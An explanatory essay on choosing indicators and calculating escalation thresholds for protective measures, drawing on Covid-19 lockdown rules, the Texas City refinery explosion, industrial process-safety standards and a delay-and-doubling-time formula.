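# Setting escalation thresholds for safeguards on leading and lagging indicators of risk

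## What escalation thresholds are and why delay matters

An escalation threshold is the value of a regularly measured quantity at which an organisation tightens its protective measures. The organisation sets this value in advance, while it has time to think. Health ministries, banks, chemical plants, famine-relief agencies and developers of artificial intelligence use such thresholds, but many of the quantities they can measure show a danger only after it has grown.

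A government that closes schools and restaurants once Covid-19 kills a certain number of people a day is responding to infections from about three weeks earlier. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* adds five days of incubation to a median of 13 days from first symptoms to death, for a total of 18. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, put the average course of fatal disease at three weeks, plus the time it takes to report the death. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, found that cases in European countries doubled about every three days until governments intervened. At that rate, cases double seven times in three weeks, so on the day deaths reach the threshold, about 128 times as many people are catching the virus as on the day when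 those who have just died caught it.

### Indicator, threshold, trigger, safeguard, level

Deaths per day are an indicator here, a quantity measured regularly because it gives information about a risk. Crossing the threshold is the trigger, and many rules add a condition, such as the indicator staying above the threshold for a week. Safeguards are the protective measures, and they are graduated if they come in levels of increasing strictness and cost. NIST, the US standards institute, defines thresholds in much the same way in its glossary of computer-security terms, as values that establish "concrete decision points" and trigger management action and escalation.

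Ontario's November 2020 scheme had all of these parts. It had five colour-coded levels, and one indicator was the number of new cases per 100,000 residents in a week. A region qualified for the red level, which carried stringent restrictions, when that number reached 40. The province gave no figure for the next level, grey or lockdown, which was for regions where trends kept worsening under the red measures. Public Health Ontario's *Jurisdictional Scan of Frameworks and Epidemiologic Indicators to Inform Public Health Measures* (2020) compared 20 jurisdictions and found that nine named their indicators without giving specific thresholds, so the public could see what officials were watching but not when they would act. Among the jurisdictions that gave a daily case rate for their strictest measures, the rate ranged from 4 to 25 per 100,000. The scan did not examine which schemes worked better.

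### Leading and lagging are relative to a harm

A leading indicator changes before a harm occurs, early enough for action to matter, while a lagging indicator changes only once the harm has begun or has happened. Which kind an indicator is depends on the harm. Hospital admissions lag infections by a week or more, so they are a poor guide for anyone trying to prevent infections. But they are a leading indicator for a hospital manager worried about running out of intensive-care beds, because those beds keep filling after admissions start to slow.

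*Flattening the curve* works out the size of this lead with a queueing model. Patients arrive in a wave and each stays for a random time, with an average of 1/μ days. If σ measures the width of the wave in days, the lag ℓ between the peak of admissions and the peak of occupied beds lies within these bounds:

(1/μ) · (μσ)² / ((μσ)² + 1) ≤ ℓ ≤ 1/μ

If the average stay is ten days, the lag is between nine and ten days for a broad wave (σ = 30 days), but the lower bound drops to five days for a steep one (σ = 10 days). The warning from admissions can therefore be shorter in faster-moving epidemics.

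An indicator can be leading in one place and lagging in another. *WHO Global Situational Alert System* compared a set of country-level Covid-19 alerts with hospital data and found that most of them came before the peak in hospital patients. In Belgium in late 2021, though, the alert level was still rising after intensive care admissions had started to fall.

### The five parts of the total delay

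The total delay is the time from a change in the true risk until the safeguards it triggers take effect. It has five parts, illustrated here by a city that watches hospital admissions during a fast epidemic. The figures for the first and last parts come from Pellis and colleagues, and the other three are assumed round numbers.

1. *The harm process reaches the indicator.* Infected people take about 4.8 days to develop symptoms and, in Britain in early 2020, took about 5.1 days more to enter hospital. That makes ten days.
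2. *The data are reported.* Hospitals need a day to send in their counts. The city then averages over seven days, as Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, recommend, so as not to overreact to chance variation or to the weekly rhythm of hospital reporting. At this speed of growth the average runs about three days behind the daily figure. Together: four days.
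3. *Someone decides.* Two days.
4. *The measure is put in place.* Schools and businesses get two days' notice.
5. *The measure takes effect.* People who caught the virus before the closure still fall ill and still arrive at the hospital, for another ten days.

| Part of the total delay | Days | Ends on day | New infections per day, as a multiple of day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm process reaches the indicator | 10 | 10 | 10 |
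| Data are reported | 4 | 14 | 25 |
| Someone decides | 2 | 16 | 40 |
| Measure is put in place | 2 | 18 | 64 |
| Measure takes effect | 10 | 28 | no further growth |

If the infections of day 0 lead to five admissions a day, admissions peak on day 28 at 320 a day. *Using influenza surveillance networks to estimate state-specific prevalence of SARS-CoV-2* gives a median of 11.2 days from hospitalisation to death, so if the city had waited for deaths from the same group of infections, it would have acted about 11 days later. The peak would then be about thirteen times higher, above 4,000 admissions a day. This calculation overstates the later peak, because in a real city frightened people would have started to stay at home long before then.

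It is too optimistic about the fifth part, however, because it assumes a closure that stops all growth at once. *Dynamics of COVID-19 under social distancing measures* simulated both a perfect intervention and one that was 70% effective. After the perfect intervention, the number of severe infections peaked about nine days later and the number of critical ones about 15 days later. With the 70% effective intervention, the peaks came 17 and 30 days later. Observed delays are of the same order of magnitude. Pellis and colleagues found that new cases in Britain and Italy fell below their previous trend eight to nine days after the first, fairly mild measures. In Britain, daily confirmed cases had risen about eightfold by then.

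Epidemiologists have begun to measure the earlier parts routinely against the 7-1-7 target: detect an outbreak within seven days of emergence, notify the responsible health authority within one day, and complete seven early response actions within seven days after that. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied it to 41 public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The median times were six days for detection, zero for notification and eight for response, but the slowest detection took 157 days, and only 11 of the 41 events met all three targets. The countries chose the events, so that share is a weak guide to outbreaks in general. The timing within the response phase is more informative. In the median event, officials decided quickly and began the first action on the day of notification,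 but they were slow to put measures in place and needed eight days to finish them all.

*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) later covered a much larger set of events, 1,435 in Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025. The median times for the target's three stages were zero, zero and two days, and half of the events met the full target. In both studies, measurement ends when the response actions are complete. The target does not cover the fifth part, which is the time until those actions reduce the harm.

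Economists divide policy delays in a similar way. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong separates the recognition lag, before policymakers know that there is a problem, from the implementation lag between recognising it and enacting a policy. Cagan and Schwartz add that a central bank can change the money stock quickly, but a long wait before that change affects the economy can cancel the advantage. The example city is in a similar position, since it controls only eight of its 28 days. Those eight are still worth reducing. If the city cut them to two, the peak would fall to a quarter, because six days are two doublings whichever part of the delay they come from.

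### Early evidence against reliable evidence

The obvious remedy is an indicator that moves sooner, but an early indicator is several steps removed from the harm, and the relation between the two can change at any of those steps. Counts of confirmed cases come early, but Yang and colleagues point out that they rise and fall with testing capacity, perhaps more than with the epidemic itself. Random swab surveys avoid that problem, but their relation to the harm can still change. *Exponential growth, high prevalence of SARS-CoV-2, and vaccine effectiveness* reports that in England the share of positive swabs tracked hospital admissions 20 days later and deaths 26 days later, until the vaccination campaign of early 2021 caused the trends to diverge. The same number of infections then led to fewer deaths, so a threshold from the previous winter would have overstated the danger.

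The lead time can change. *Case growth analysis to inform local response to COVID-19 epidemic* followed one US community through two large waves. Rapid growth among hospital patients began 12 days after rapid growth in the community in the first wave and 36 days after it in the second.

These problems affect later indicators less. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* found that England's official estimate of how many people each infected person goes on to infect followed cases, admissions and deaths well, with a delay. Deaths are the latest evidence and, under-reporting aside, the clearest on whether policies are slowing transmission. A designer therefore has to choose between risking false alarms with early indicators, where safeguards tighten although the harm would not have followed, and risking misses with late ones, where the trigger comes too late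 to help or does not come at all. Governments chose differently in March 2020. Italy ordered its national lockdown after 366 deaths, while South Africa began one with 927 known cases and no deaths.

Yang and colleagues compared several rules in 300 simulated epidemics in Austin, Texas, a metropolitan area with 331 intensive-care beds for Covid-19 patients.

| Rule for the strictest level | Chance that demand exceeds intensive-care capacity | Median days in the strictest level |
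|---|---|---|
| New cases above 25 per 100,000 a day | 0% | 42 |
| Hospital admissions above 120 a day | 2.7% | 14 |
| Covid-19 patients in more than 60% of intensive-care beds | 38% | 39 |

Under the early rule, from the Harvard Global Health Institute, hospitals never overflowed, but the city stayed closed three times as long as under the rule based on admissions. Under the late rule, adapted from France, hospitals overflowed and closures were still long, because closures that began late had to last. Part of the gap is due to tuning, since the researchers optimised the admissions thresholds for Austin but not the other two rules. In Duque and colleagues' earlier model of the same city, a badly placed threshold on the right indicator, 50 admissions a day, added more than 150 days of lockdown, which shows how much tuning can matter. Even so, tuning alone is unlikely to explain the late rule's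 poor ranking. Patients reach intensive care late in the illness, so by the time its beds are 60% full, many of the people who will need the rest are already infected.

### How much delay a harm forgives

How much harm a delay does depends on how the risk grows. In the example, 18 days passed between the first five admissions and the peak. Admissions doubled every three days, so they rose from five to 320. If they had grown by one more each day, they would have reached 23. When growth is steady, the harm from a late response is roughly proportional to the delay, and a modest safety margin (the distance between the threshold and the level that the risk must never reach) covers it. When the risk keeps doubling, that level has to be a multiple of the threshold, so the calculation of a threshold starts from the growth rate and the total delay. Extra capacity makes up for little of the delay.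 Pellis and colleagues note that a region that managed to double its hospital beds would gain three days.

Abrupt harms are mild up to a point and severe beyond it. *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach* divides the load on US hospitals into zones, with severe strain starting at 50,000 additional daily patients, crisis at 100,000, and systemic collapse above 150,000. If daily patients doubled every three days, the country would go from the start of severe strain to collapse in under five days. The indicator may look tolerable for most of the total delay, and past experience with tolerable values is a poor guide to what happens at higher ones.

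Delay matters most when the harm is irreversible. A city that closes too late in one wave of an epidemic can learn from its lagging indicators and close sooner in the next, but that doesn't help the people who died in the first. When even one occurrence is unacceptable, a count of occurrences can't serve as the trigger, so the designer must find an indicator that comes before the first one. AI developers' safety frameworks use such an indicator when they tie safeguards to what a model is able to do.

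### Where the words come from

"Leading" and "lagging" entered common use through the study of business cycles. Mitchell and Burns (1961), in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, a bulletin first published in May 1938, analysed the timing of 487 monthly or quarterly series to find the most dependable signs of an economic recovery. *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* traces the first set of leading, coincident and lagging indicators to that bulletin, and reports that the leading ones were the first to show the recovery of June 1938. Economists also learned early that leading indicators can give false alarms. *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators* advises against relying on any single leading series, because different ones work under different conditions.

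Industrial safety uses the terms "leading" and "lagging" for a different purpose. Its lagging indicators are injuries and spills. Typical leading indicators are overdue inspections and failed alarm tests, which a plant manager can act on directly, unlike a recession forecaster with economic indicators. The practice of linking indicators to levels of response came from disease surveillance. A recent example is the plan for respiratory epidemics in the Italian region of Lombardy. *Monitoring and Early Warning System* describes the plan's levels, which run from "ordinary regime" to "epidemic activation", each with its own indicators, thresholds and prescribed actions for the health services.

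### The designer's decisions, in order

The designer first defines the harm to be prevented and how much risk of it the organisation will accept. O'Reilly's *Thresholds and Risk Appetite* calls it poor practice to start from the available data instead, and the Austin rules show why, since an indicator that suits one harm can be too late for another. The designer then chooses an indicator that moves early enough before the harm and is reliable enough to act on. To set the threshold, the designer estimates the total delay and the speed of growth, works back from the unacceptable level, and adjusts the result for the consequences of false alarms and misses. The next decisions are how many levels to use, what conditions allow stepping down, and whether a forecast alone may set off a trigger. Finally, the designer decides who may override the rule once its threshold has been crossed, and what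 they must do to justify it.

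## Choosing the indicator

Designers who know which harm they want to prevent can usually find many easily counted quantities that seem related to it. A usable indicator has a causal link to the harm and moves early enough for the response to take effect. It must also be reliably measurable and hard to manipulate, and its range must extend as far as the danger does. BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, had many indicators, but its managers focused mostly on one with no causal link to explosions.

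### What an indicator has to do

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a processing unit after maintenance. According to the final report of the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery had looked safe by its injury rate. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) reports that the rate was one third of the industry average, and that it improved so much in 2004 that BP paid the whole workforce an extra bonus. Three people had died at the site that year, but the official rate excludes deaths.

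Falls, crushed limbs and vehicle accidents account for most of the injuries in such a rate. Engineers call preventing these accidents personal safety, and preventing leaks, fires and explosions process safety. The two have different causes, so a refinery can get better at one while it gets worse at the other. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's US refineries. It concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable (quoted in Izundu, *Oil & Gas Journal*).

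BP had a better indicator, losses of containment, but did little with it. A loss of containment is an escape of a hazardous substance from the equipment meant to hold it, and it can lead to an explosion. Hopkins notes that Texas City recorded 399 losses of containment in 2002 and 607 in 2004. That is an increase of 208, whereas chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 32 between two such years if the events were independent. But the bonus schemes rewarded low injury rates and did not count losses of containment.

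An indicator's lead time has to be longer than the delay between taking the measurement and completing the response. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid in the tower stood at 158 feet, and the explosion came at 1:20. An alarm at that height would have left 16 minutes to stop the pumps, drain the tower and evacuate the nearby office trailers where the victims were. A lower threshold would have left much more time. But lowering the threshold doesn't help if the indicator barely moves until shortly before the harm. Infrequent measurement also leaves less time to respond, since a quarterly audit can find a problem that is already three months old.

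Reliable measurement requires enough events to count. If a plant has one serious leak every two years on average, the chance of a year without a leak is 61%. If the plant deteriorates until leaks are twice as frequent, the chance is still 37%, so a year without a leak is weak evidence of safety. Hopkins describes this as a zoom effect. A regulator can compute a meaningful death rate for an entire industry, but a single site may go many years without a death, so its managers need something more frequent to count. They also need to define it precisely. The Baker Panel's definition of a fire includes soot inside a distillation tower and a short circuit in a 120-volt switch, but not a fire in an office rubbish bin.

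An indicator becomes less reliable once pay or restrictions depend on it. Measures of activity are especially easy to improve without improving safety. A manager whose target is the number of people trained can shorten the course, and Hopkins points out that this requires no dishonesty, whereas under-reporting equipment failures does. At Texas City, the CSB found that staff signed off on safety requirements they had not met. Some also feared retaliation for reporting problems, so a low count of reported problems would make the site look safer than it was. In an epidemic, a region just below its lockdown threshold has a similar incentive to avoid crossing it by testing fewer people, but it can't easily hide patients who need a hospital bed.

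The tower's level display also had too short a range. The tower was 170 feet tall, but the display's scale ended at about 10 feet. When the liquid stood at 158 feet, the display read 7.9 feet, or 78% of its scale. It had shown a falling level while the tower filled, rather than staying at its maximum, where it might have made the operators suspicious. Other indicators can run out of range too. A laboratory that can process 1,000 samples a day can't find more than 1,000 infections a day, and AI developers have a similar problem when models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. A designer can check for this in advance by working out what value the indicator would take at the level of risk that must never be reached, and whether the instrument could register it.

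### The industrial debate about leading and lagging

The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* (third edition, August 2021) is the oil industry's standard for process-safety indicators. Its four tiers cover the whole progression from poor discipline to disaster.

| Tier | What companies count | Who defines it | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses of containment with greater consequences | API | Public reporting |
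| 2 | Losses of containment with lesser consequences | API | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | The company | Internal use |
| 4 | Weaknesses in operating discipline and management | The company | Internal use |

*Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, classes the first two tiers as lagging and the other two as leading. It draws the tiers as a pyramid, with rare, severe events at the top, and argues that more frequent events near the bottom may mean a severe one is close. Keim, testifying for API, described the tiers as a continuum from most lagging to most leading and said the standard requires companies to use all four.

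The pyramid is plausible only if the small events and the large ones have common causes. Hopkins cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who traced the confusion between personal and process safety to an older accident triangle. Many people misread that triangle as showing that minor accidents lead to major ones. API's version avoids that error by counting only process events. Its public tiers also allow comparisons between companies, because everyone uses the same definitions. A threshold for the lower tiers can't simply be copied from one plant to another, because each company decides what to count in those tiers.

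In *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises companies to start from what can go wrong, identify the control that prevents it, and choose a lagging indicator and at least one leading indicator for that control. For inspection and maintenance, the lagging indicator might be the number of safety-critical machines that break down through wear, and the leading indicator the percentage of such machines inspected on schedule. Each leading indicator has a tolerance, and senior managers must be told when results fall outside it. HSE wants the management team, rather than the person responsible for the activity, to set this tolerance, which removes one opportunity for manipulation.

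The pair is most informative when the leading and lagging indicators give conflicting results. If inspections are on schedule but machines still wear out and fail, HSE concludes that the control is probably ineffective. If inspections are late but nothing fails, it suspects that the leading indicator is too far removed from what keeps the plant safe. The second conclusion needs more caution because, where failures are rare, a year without any may be luck. HSE itself says that chance often determines whether a failure has minor or catastrophic results.

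Hopkins doubts that the terms are clear enough for this kind of scheme. He took three indicators for safety alarms from HSE's guide and classified them in the three ways the guide suggests.

| Indicator | By HSE's formal definition | By most of HSE's examples | By HSE's contrast of inputs and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms tested on schedule | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Share of alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
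| Number of alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

He found the Baker Panel just as inconsistent. It blamed BP for relying on lagging indicators, although the injury rate was a poor indicator because it measured the wrong hazard. The panel's most important proposal was a combined count of fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries, all of which it classed as lagging.

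Hopkins therefore chooses indicators by whether events are frequent enough to yield a rate, rather than by whether they are labelled leading or lagging. If controls fail in use often enough, managers should count those failures. Otherwise, they should move back along the chain of causes only until they reach events frequent enough to count. His example is China's coal mines, where thousands of miners died each year at the time. If the mines doubled their safety audits but the death rate stayed the same, the extra audits would not show that safety had improved.

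That is a good rule for judging whether safety management works, but an escalation threshold has a different purpose. Deaths in coal mines are frequent enough to measure, but a threshold on deaths would tighten safeguards only after miners had died, so timing still matters. Indicators are leading or lagging relative to a harm, so the same indicator can be both. A failed alarm test is a lagging indicator of poor maintenance and a leading indicator of a possible explosion.

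Some warnings are too unusual to track by counting. Before the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, equipment became abnormally cold, which Hopkins says the operator should have treated as a warning. At Texas City, the CSB found eight earlier serious releases from the same vent stack, and high liquid levels in the tower during most start-ups. Neither BP nor the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, investigated them. Setting a threshold on a rate does not replace investigating such events individually.

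### Comparing indicators by their results

A designer who can simulate the harm can compare indicators by the results they produce. *Assessment of event-triggered policies of nonpharmaceutical interventions based on epidemiological indicators* (Castillo-Laborde, de Wolff and colleagues, 2020) does this for Covid-19 lockdowns. It takes one indicator and simulates the same epidemic repeatedly, changing the threshold each time. Each run produces a peak in hospital demand and a share of time in lockdown, and plotting these against each other gives a trade-off curve. Along the curve, higher thresholds mean less time in lockdown but a higher peak.

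The designer then draws the curve for a second indicator. If the second curve lies below the first everywhere, the second indicator is the better choice because it needs less lockdown to achieve any given peak. If the curves cross, the designer decides what peak the hospitals can handle and picks the indicator that needs the least lockdown at that peak. Unlike the Austin comparison, this method tunes every indicator's threshold to the same target.

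The researchers tested two ways of turning daily figures into an indicator. If O(t) is the number of patients or detected infections on day t, and the observation window goes back Δ = 14 days, the indicators are:

average level = [O(t − Δ) + … + O(t)] / (Δ + 1)

average change = [O(t) − O(t − Δ)] / (Δ + 1)

Lockdown starts when the indicator exceeds its threshold and ends when it no longer does, with at least 14 days between switches. Each switch takes 14 days to reach its full effect.

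The first case simulated five years from September 2020 in the Santiago region of Chile, which has 7.1 million people. The target was a peak of 1,200 intensive-care patients, roughly the number of beds available that October. The second case was China, with a target of 7 million Covid-19 patients in hospital, including those outside intensive care.

| Indicator | Time in lockdown, Santiago | Time in lockdown, China |
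|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients, average level | 36% | 57% |
| Hospital patients, average change | 29% | 71% |
| Detected infections, average level | 31% | 31% |
| Detected infections, average change | 26% | 74% |

In Santiago, the average number of intensive-care patients was the worst indicator. To keep the peak at 1,200, the lockdown had to start when the average reached 253, about a fifth of capacity, because so many future patients were already infected. Using the change in the number of intensive-care patients instead reduced time in lockdown by about 130 days over the five years and required no new data. The curve for this indicator was close to those for the two indicators based on infections. When the curves are this close, Castillo-Laborde and colleagues suggest choosing the change in intensive-care patients, because hospital data are more reliable than infection counts.

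In China the 14-day average of detected infections did best, with 31% of the time spent in lockdown against 57% for the next best indicator. But no government is likely to adopt the thresholds behind these figures. Lockdowns started at an average of about 3.9 million detected infectious people under the infection rule, and at an average of 21 patients, in a country of 1.4 billion, under the rule based on hospital patients. The result is good evidence that the choice of indicator can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that infections were the right choice for China.

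The ranking also differs between the two cases. Indicators of change did well in Santiago but came last in China, so a designer can't assume that the best indicator in one place will be the best in another. The ranking may even change over time in the same place, because the curves depend on how far the epidemic has progressed when the simulation starts. Castillo-Laborde and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the comparison as the epidemic develops.

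### When detection changes

Both models assume that testing finds a fixed share d of infected people, so a threshold of θ detected infections corresponds to θ/d actual ones. If a city runs short of tests and d halves, the threshold triggers a lockdown at twice as many actual infections, which in a growing epidemic is one doubling time late. If the city opens new test centres and d doubles, the lockdown is triggered at half as many. The trade-off curve for detected infections doesn't account for either error.

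The faster an epidemic grows, the more detection has to fall before hospital admissions become the better indicator. Suppose detected infections run five days ahead of admissions. If infections double every three days, they grow by a factor of 2^(5/3), or about 3.2, during that lead, so detection would have to fall by more than two thirds to cancel the growth. If they double every ten days, the factor is 1.4, and a fall of about 30% is enough. Slow test results shorten the lead, so a smaller fall is enough. Early detection is therefore most useful in fast epidemics, but these are also the most likely to exhaust the supply of tests.

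A city whose test capacity is changing may be right to track hospital admissions, as Austin did, even if infections perform better as an indicator in a simulation. Admissions are also only one step away from a shortage of beds, so they remain informative when vaccination weakens the link between infections and severe illness, as it did in England in early 2021. But a small county that admits two patients a week has too few to calculate a useful trend, and might have to count infections or use admissions from the wider region.

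### Warnings of abrupt change

Some harms occur without a warning change in the level of any obvious quantity. A shallow lake can stay clear for years while nutrients accumulate, then turn murky within a season once there are too many nutrients for its clear state to remain stable. To anticipate such tipping points, ecologists and climate scientists look at a quantity's fluctuations as well as its level.

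Their reasoning is that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is known as critical slowing down. In the simplest model, x is the distance from the normal state and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one day:

x(t + 1) = φ · x(t) + random shock

An eighth of a disturbance remains after three days if φ is 0.5, and about half remains if φ is 0.8. As φ approaches 1, each day's value resembles the previous day's more closely, so the autocorrelation, which equals φ in this model, rises. The disturbances also accumulate, so the variance rises. It equals s²/(1 − φ²), where s² is the variance of the daily shocks, and it roughly doubles when φ goes from 0.5 to 0.8.

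Such a change is hard to detect in practice. Suppose an analyst compares the autocorrelation in two successive periods and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. A standard large-sample approximation gives the chance of detecting a real rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.8.

| Daily observations in each period | Chance of noticing the rise |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 26% |
| 50 | about 54% |
| 200 | about 98% |

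With 50 observations in each period, the analyst needs 100 days of data to do little better than a coin toss. Hospitals in a fast epidemic fill up long before that. Checking more often doesn't solve the problem, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Twelve independent checks in a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm even if the system is stable.

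More data won't help if the model doesn't fit the harm. A large shock can make a system collapse while it is still far from its tipping point, with no slowing down beforehand. Many abrupt harms involve no tipping point of this kind. A hospital overflows because patients outnumber beds, and the Texas City tower overflowed because liquid went in and none came out. Variance can also rise for harmless reasons, such as larger shocks or less precise measurements. Analysts can count the method's misses by examining systems that collapsed, but they also need to examine stable systems to count its false alarms. Rising variance and autocorrelation are too uncertain to be the only trigger for a costly safeguard, but they are reasonable grounds for measuring more often or inspecting the system directly.

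### Combining indicators

Since few indicators pass every test, most designers use several and must decide what happens when only some of them cross their thresholds. Under an "any one crossed" rule, safeguards tighten as soon as the first indicator crosses, while under an "all crossed" rule they wait for the last. Suppose three independent indicators would each give a false alarm in 10% of quiet periods and miss 20% of real dangers. The "any one crossed" rule would then give a false alarm in about 27% of quiet periods and miss about 1% of real dangers, while the "all crossed" rule would give a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet periods and miss about 49% of real dangers.

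| Rule | False alarms in quiet periods | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of three crossed | 27% | 0.8% |
| At least two of three crossed | 2.8% | 10% |
| All three crossed | 0.1% | 49% |

The "any" rule suits severe or irreversible harms with safeguards that can be applied and removed with little disruption. The "all" rule suits safeguards that do great damage when applied unnecessarily, provided that the harm develops slowly enough to wait for the slowest indicator. That wait is a serious drawback in an epidemic. If a lockdown requires high infections, high admissions and high intensive-care occupancy, it will usually begin only once occupancy is high, so the earlier indicators do not speed up the response. Requiring two out of three reduces both kinds of error in this example. Other rules give the indicators different roles, as the US Centers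 for Disease Control and Prevention did with three indicators in its Covid-19 community levels.

The "any" rule becomes less useful as organisations add indicators. HSE suggests that a site's traffic light could turn red if the light for any of its installations is red. If a site had two installations with six control systems each, and each system's indicator were red 5% of the time independently of the others, the site's light would be red 46% of the time. Managers would soon stop treating red as a reason to act. As an alternative, HSE suggests giving more weight to the controls that matter most at each installation, and it advises companies to keep the number of indicators small.

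Castillo-Laborde and colleagues see unreliable data as a natural reason to use several indicators, but they consider it unclear whether adding indicators would improve the balance of costs and benefits if all the data were reliable. In the multi-indicator policy they propose for study, any one indicator above its threshold can start a lockdown, which can end only when every indicator is at or below its threshold.

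Unreliable data justify a second indicator only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Infection counts and the share of tests that are positive depend on the same laboratories, while hospital admissions come from a separate source. The tower at Texas City had a level display and a separate high-level alarm, and either could have warned the operators. If each failed 20% of the time, independently of the other, both would fail 4% of the time. But the same refinery maintained both, and the CSB found that the refinery had let equipment run until it failed. Staff had reported faults in the level display before the start-up, and BP started the unit anyway. On the day of the explosion, the display was wrong and the alarm did not sound.

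## Working back from the harm to the threshold

After choosing an indicator, a designer must decide which value should trigger the safeguards. When a risk grows exponentially, the designer can calculate this value from the highest level the organisation can tolerate, the total delay, and the risk's doubling time. Officials in Austin, Texas, used an elaborate version of this calculation for the Covid-19 alert system they introduced in May 2020, but had to revise the result before the system's first winter.

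### The formula

The calculation needs four symbols:

- C is the level that the harmful quantity must not exceed, for example 200 hospital admissions a day in a city whose hospitals can take no more.
- T is the doubling time, the number of days in which the quantity doubles if nobody intervenes.
- D is the total delay in days, counted from the day the quantity reaches the threshold to the day the safeguards stop its growth.
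- θ (theta) is the threshold.

The quantity equals θ on the day it reaches the threshold, 2θ after T days, 4θ after 2T days, and θ · 2^(t/T) after t days. Growth stops after D days, so the peak is θ · 2^(D/T). The peak stays within the limit only if

θ ≤ C / 2^(D/T)

With C = 200 and D = 21 days, the highest safe threshold depends on the doubling time as follows.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 21 days | Growth during the delay | Highest safe threshold | Safety margin |
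|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.5 | 2.8-fold | 71 | 129 |
| 7 days | 3 | 8-fold | 25 | 175 |
| 3.5 days | 6 | 64-fold | 3 | 197 |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth during the delay, so the threshold drops steeply. If admissions double every two weeks, the city can wait until they reach a third of hospital capacity. If they double every 3.5 days, it has to act at three admissions a day, when the hospitals still look almost idle.

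The designer has to count D in the same quantity as C. The example city in the first section had a total delay of 28 days, including ten days before infections turned into admissions. If the city sets both its limit and its threshold in admissions, those ten days are already over when admissions reach the threshold, so D is 18 days. With a limit of 320 admissions a day and a doubling time of three days, the highest safe threshold is 320 / 2^6, or five a day. Using all 28 days would count the lag between infection and admission twice and give a threshold of half an admission a day.

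The formula also assumes that the safeguards stop all growth. If they only slow it, the quantity keeps rising after day D, and the designer must also divide by that remaining growth. Suppose that admissions double every seven days until the safeguards take effect, then rise for another 14 days at a rate that would double them in 28. The slower growth multiplies admissions by 2^(14/28), or about 1.4, so the highest safe threshold falls from 25 to 18.

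### Errors in the growth rate

The doubling time is often the least certain number in the formula, and because it is in the exponent, a moderate error has a large effect. A city that expects admissions to double every seven days sets its threshold at 25. If they instead double every 14 days, the city acts three weeks earlier than it had to, and admissions peak at 71. If they double every 3.5 days, admissions peak at 1,600, eight times the limit.

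The British government's scientific advisers made an error of this kind in March 2020. According to Pellis and colleagues, their consensus was that cases doubled every five to six days, in line with early studies from China, while British cases were doubling about every three days. A planner using the advisers' estimate, with a limit of 200 and a delay of 21 days, would have set the threshold between 11 and 18 instead of the correct 1.6, and admissions would have peaked between about 1,400 and 2,300. Two independent analyses presented on 20 March both found a doubling time of three days. The advisers quickly revised their estimate, and the government closed pubs and restaurants the same day the analyses were presented.

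Under-reporting distorts the estimate only if the share of infections that testing finds changes over time. While that share is constant, reported cases double as fast as real ones. If it falls because laboratories cannot keep up, the epidemic looks slower than it is, so the threshold will be too high. Pellis and colleagues therefore checked the Italian case counts against hospital and intensive-care data, which grew at similar rates.

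Even good estimates of the doubling time can leave a wide range of safe thresholds. Pellis and colleagues found doubling times from 2.2 to 4.3 days across European countries, and these correspond to safe thresholds between 0.3 and 7 in the example. When exceeding the limit is much worse than acting early, the designer should use the shortest doubling time in the range. Errors in the delay also matter, though they are easier to avoid. At a doubling time of 3.5 days, postponing a decision over a weekend raises the peak by about 50%.

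### When no threshold is low enough

A threshold is usable only if the indicator can register it and officials can tell it apart from chance. If m is the smallest usable value, a safe threshold exists only if

D ≤ T · log₂(C/m)

With C = 200 and m = 1, the delay can be at most 7.6 doubling times. That is 54 days if admissions double every week and 27 days if they double every 3.5 days. If officials need to see at least ten admissions a day before they trust the figure, the limit falls to 4.3 doubling times, or 30 and 15 days respectively. With that minimum, a city with a delay of 21 days and a doubling time of 3.5 days has no usable threshold on admissions.

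The caution about small numbers is reasonable. If patients arrive independently and the true average is three a day, fewer than three will arrive on 42% of days by chance. If the true average is only 1.5, three or more will arrive on 19% of days. A weekly average is steadier, but in a wave this fast its three-day lag lowers the highest safe threshold from 3.1 to 1.7.

An organisation can also discover that it has already passed the highest safe threshold. On 23 March 2020, Pellis and colleagues told a government modelling group that British hospital and intensive-care demand would probably exceed the National Health Service's limits even if the government intervened at once. The previous days' measures had not yet had time to affect the data, and the government could not safely wait until they did. The first national lockdown came into force the next day.

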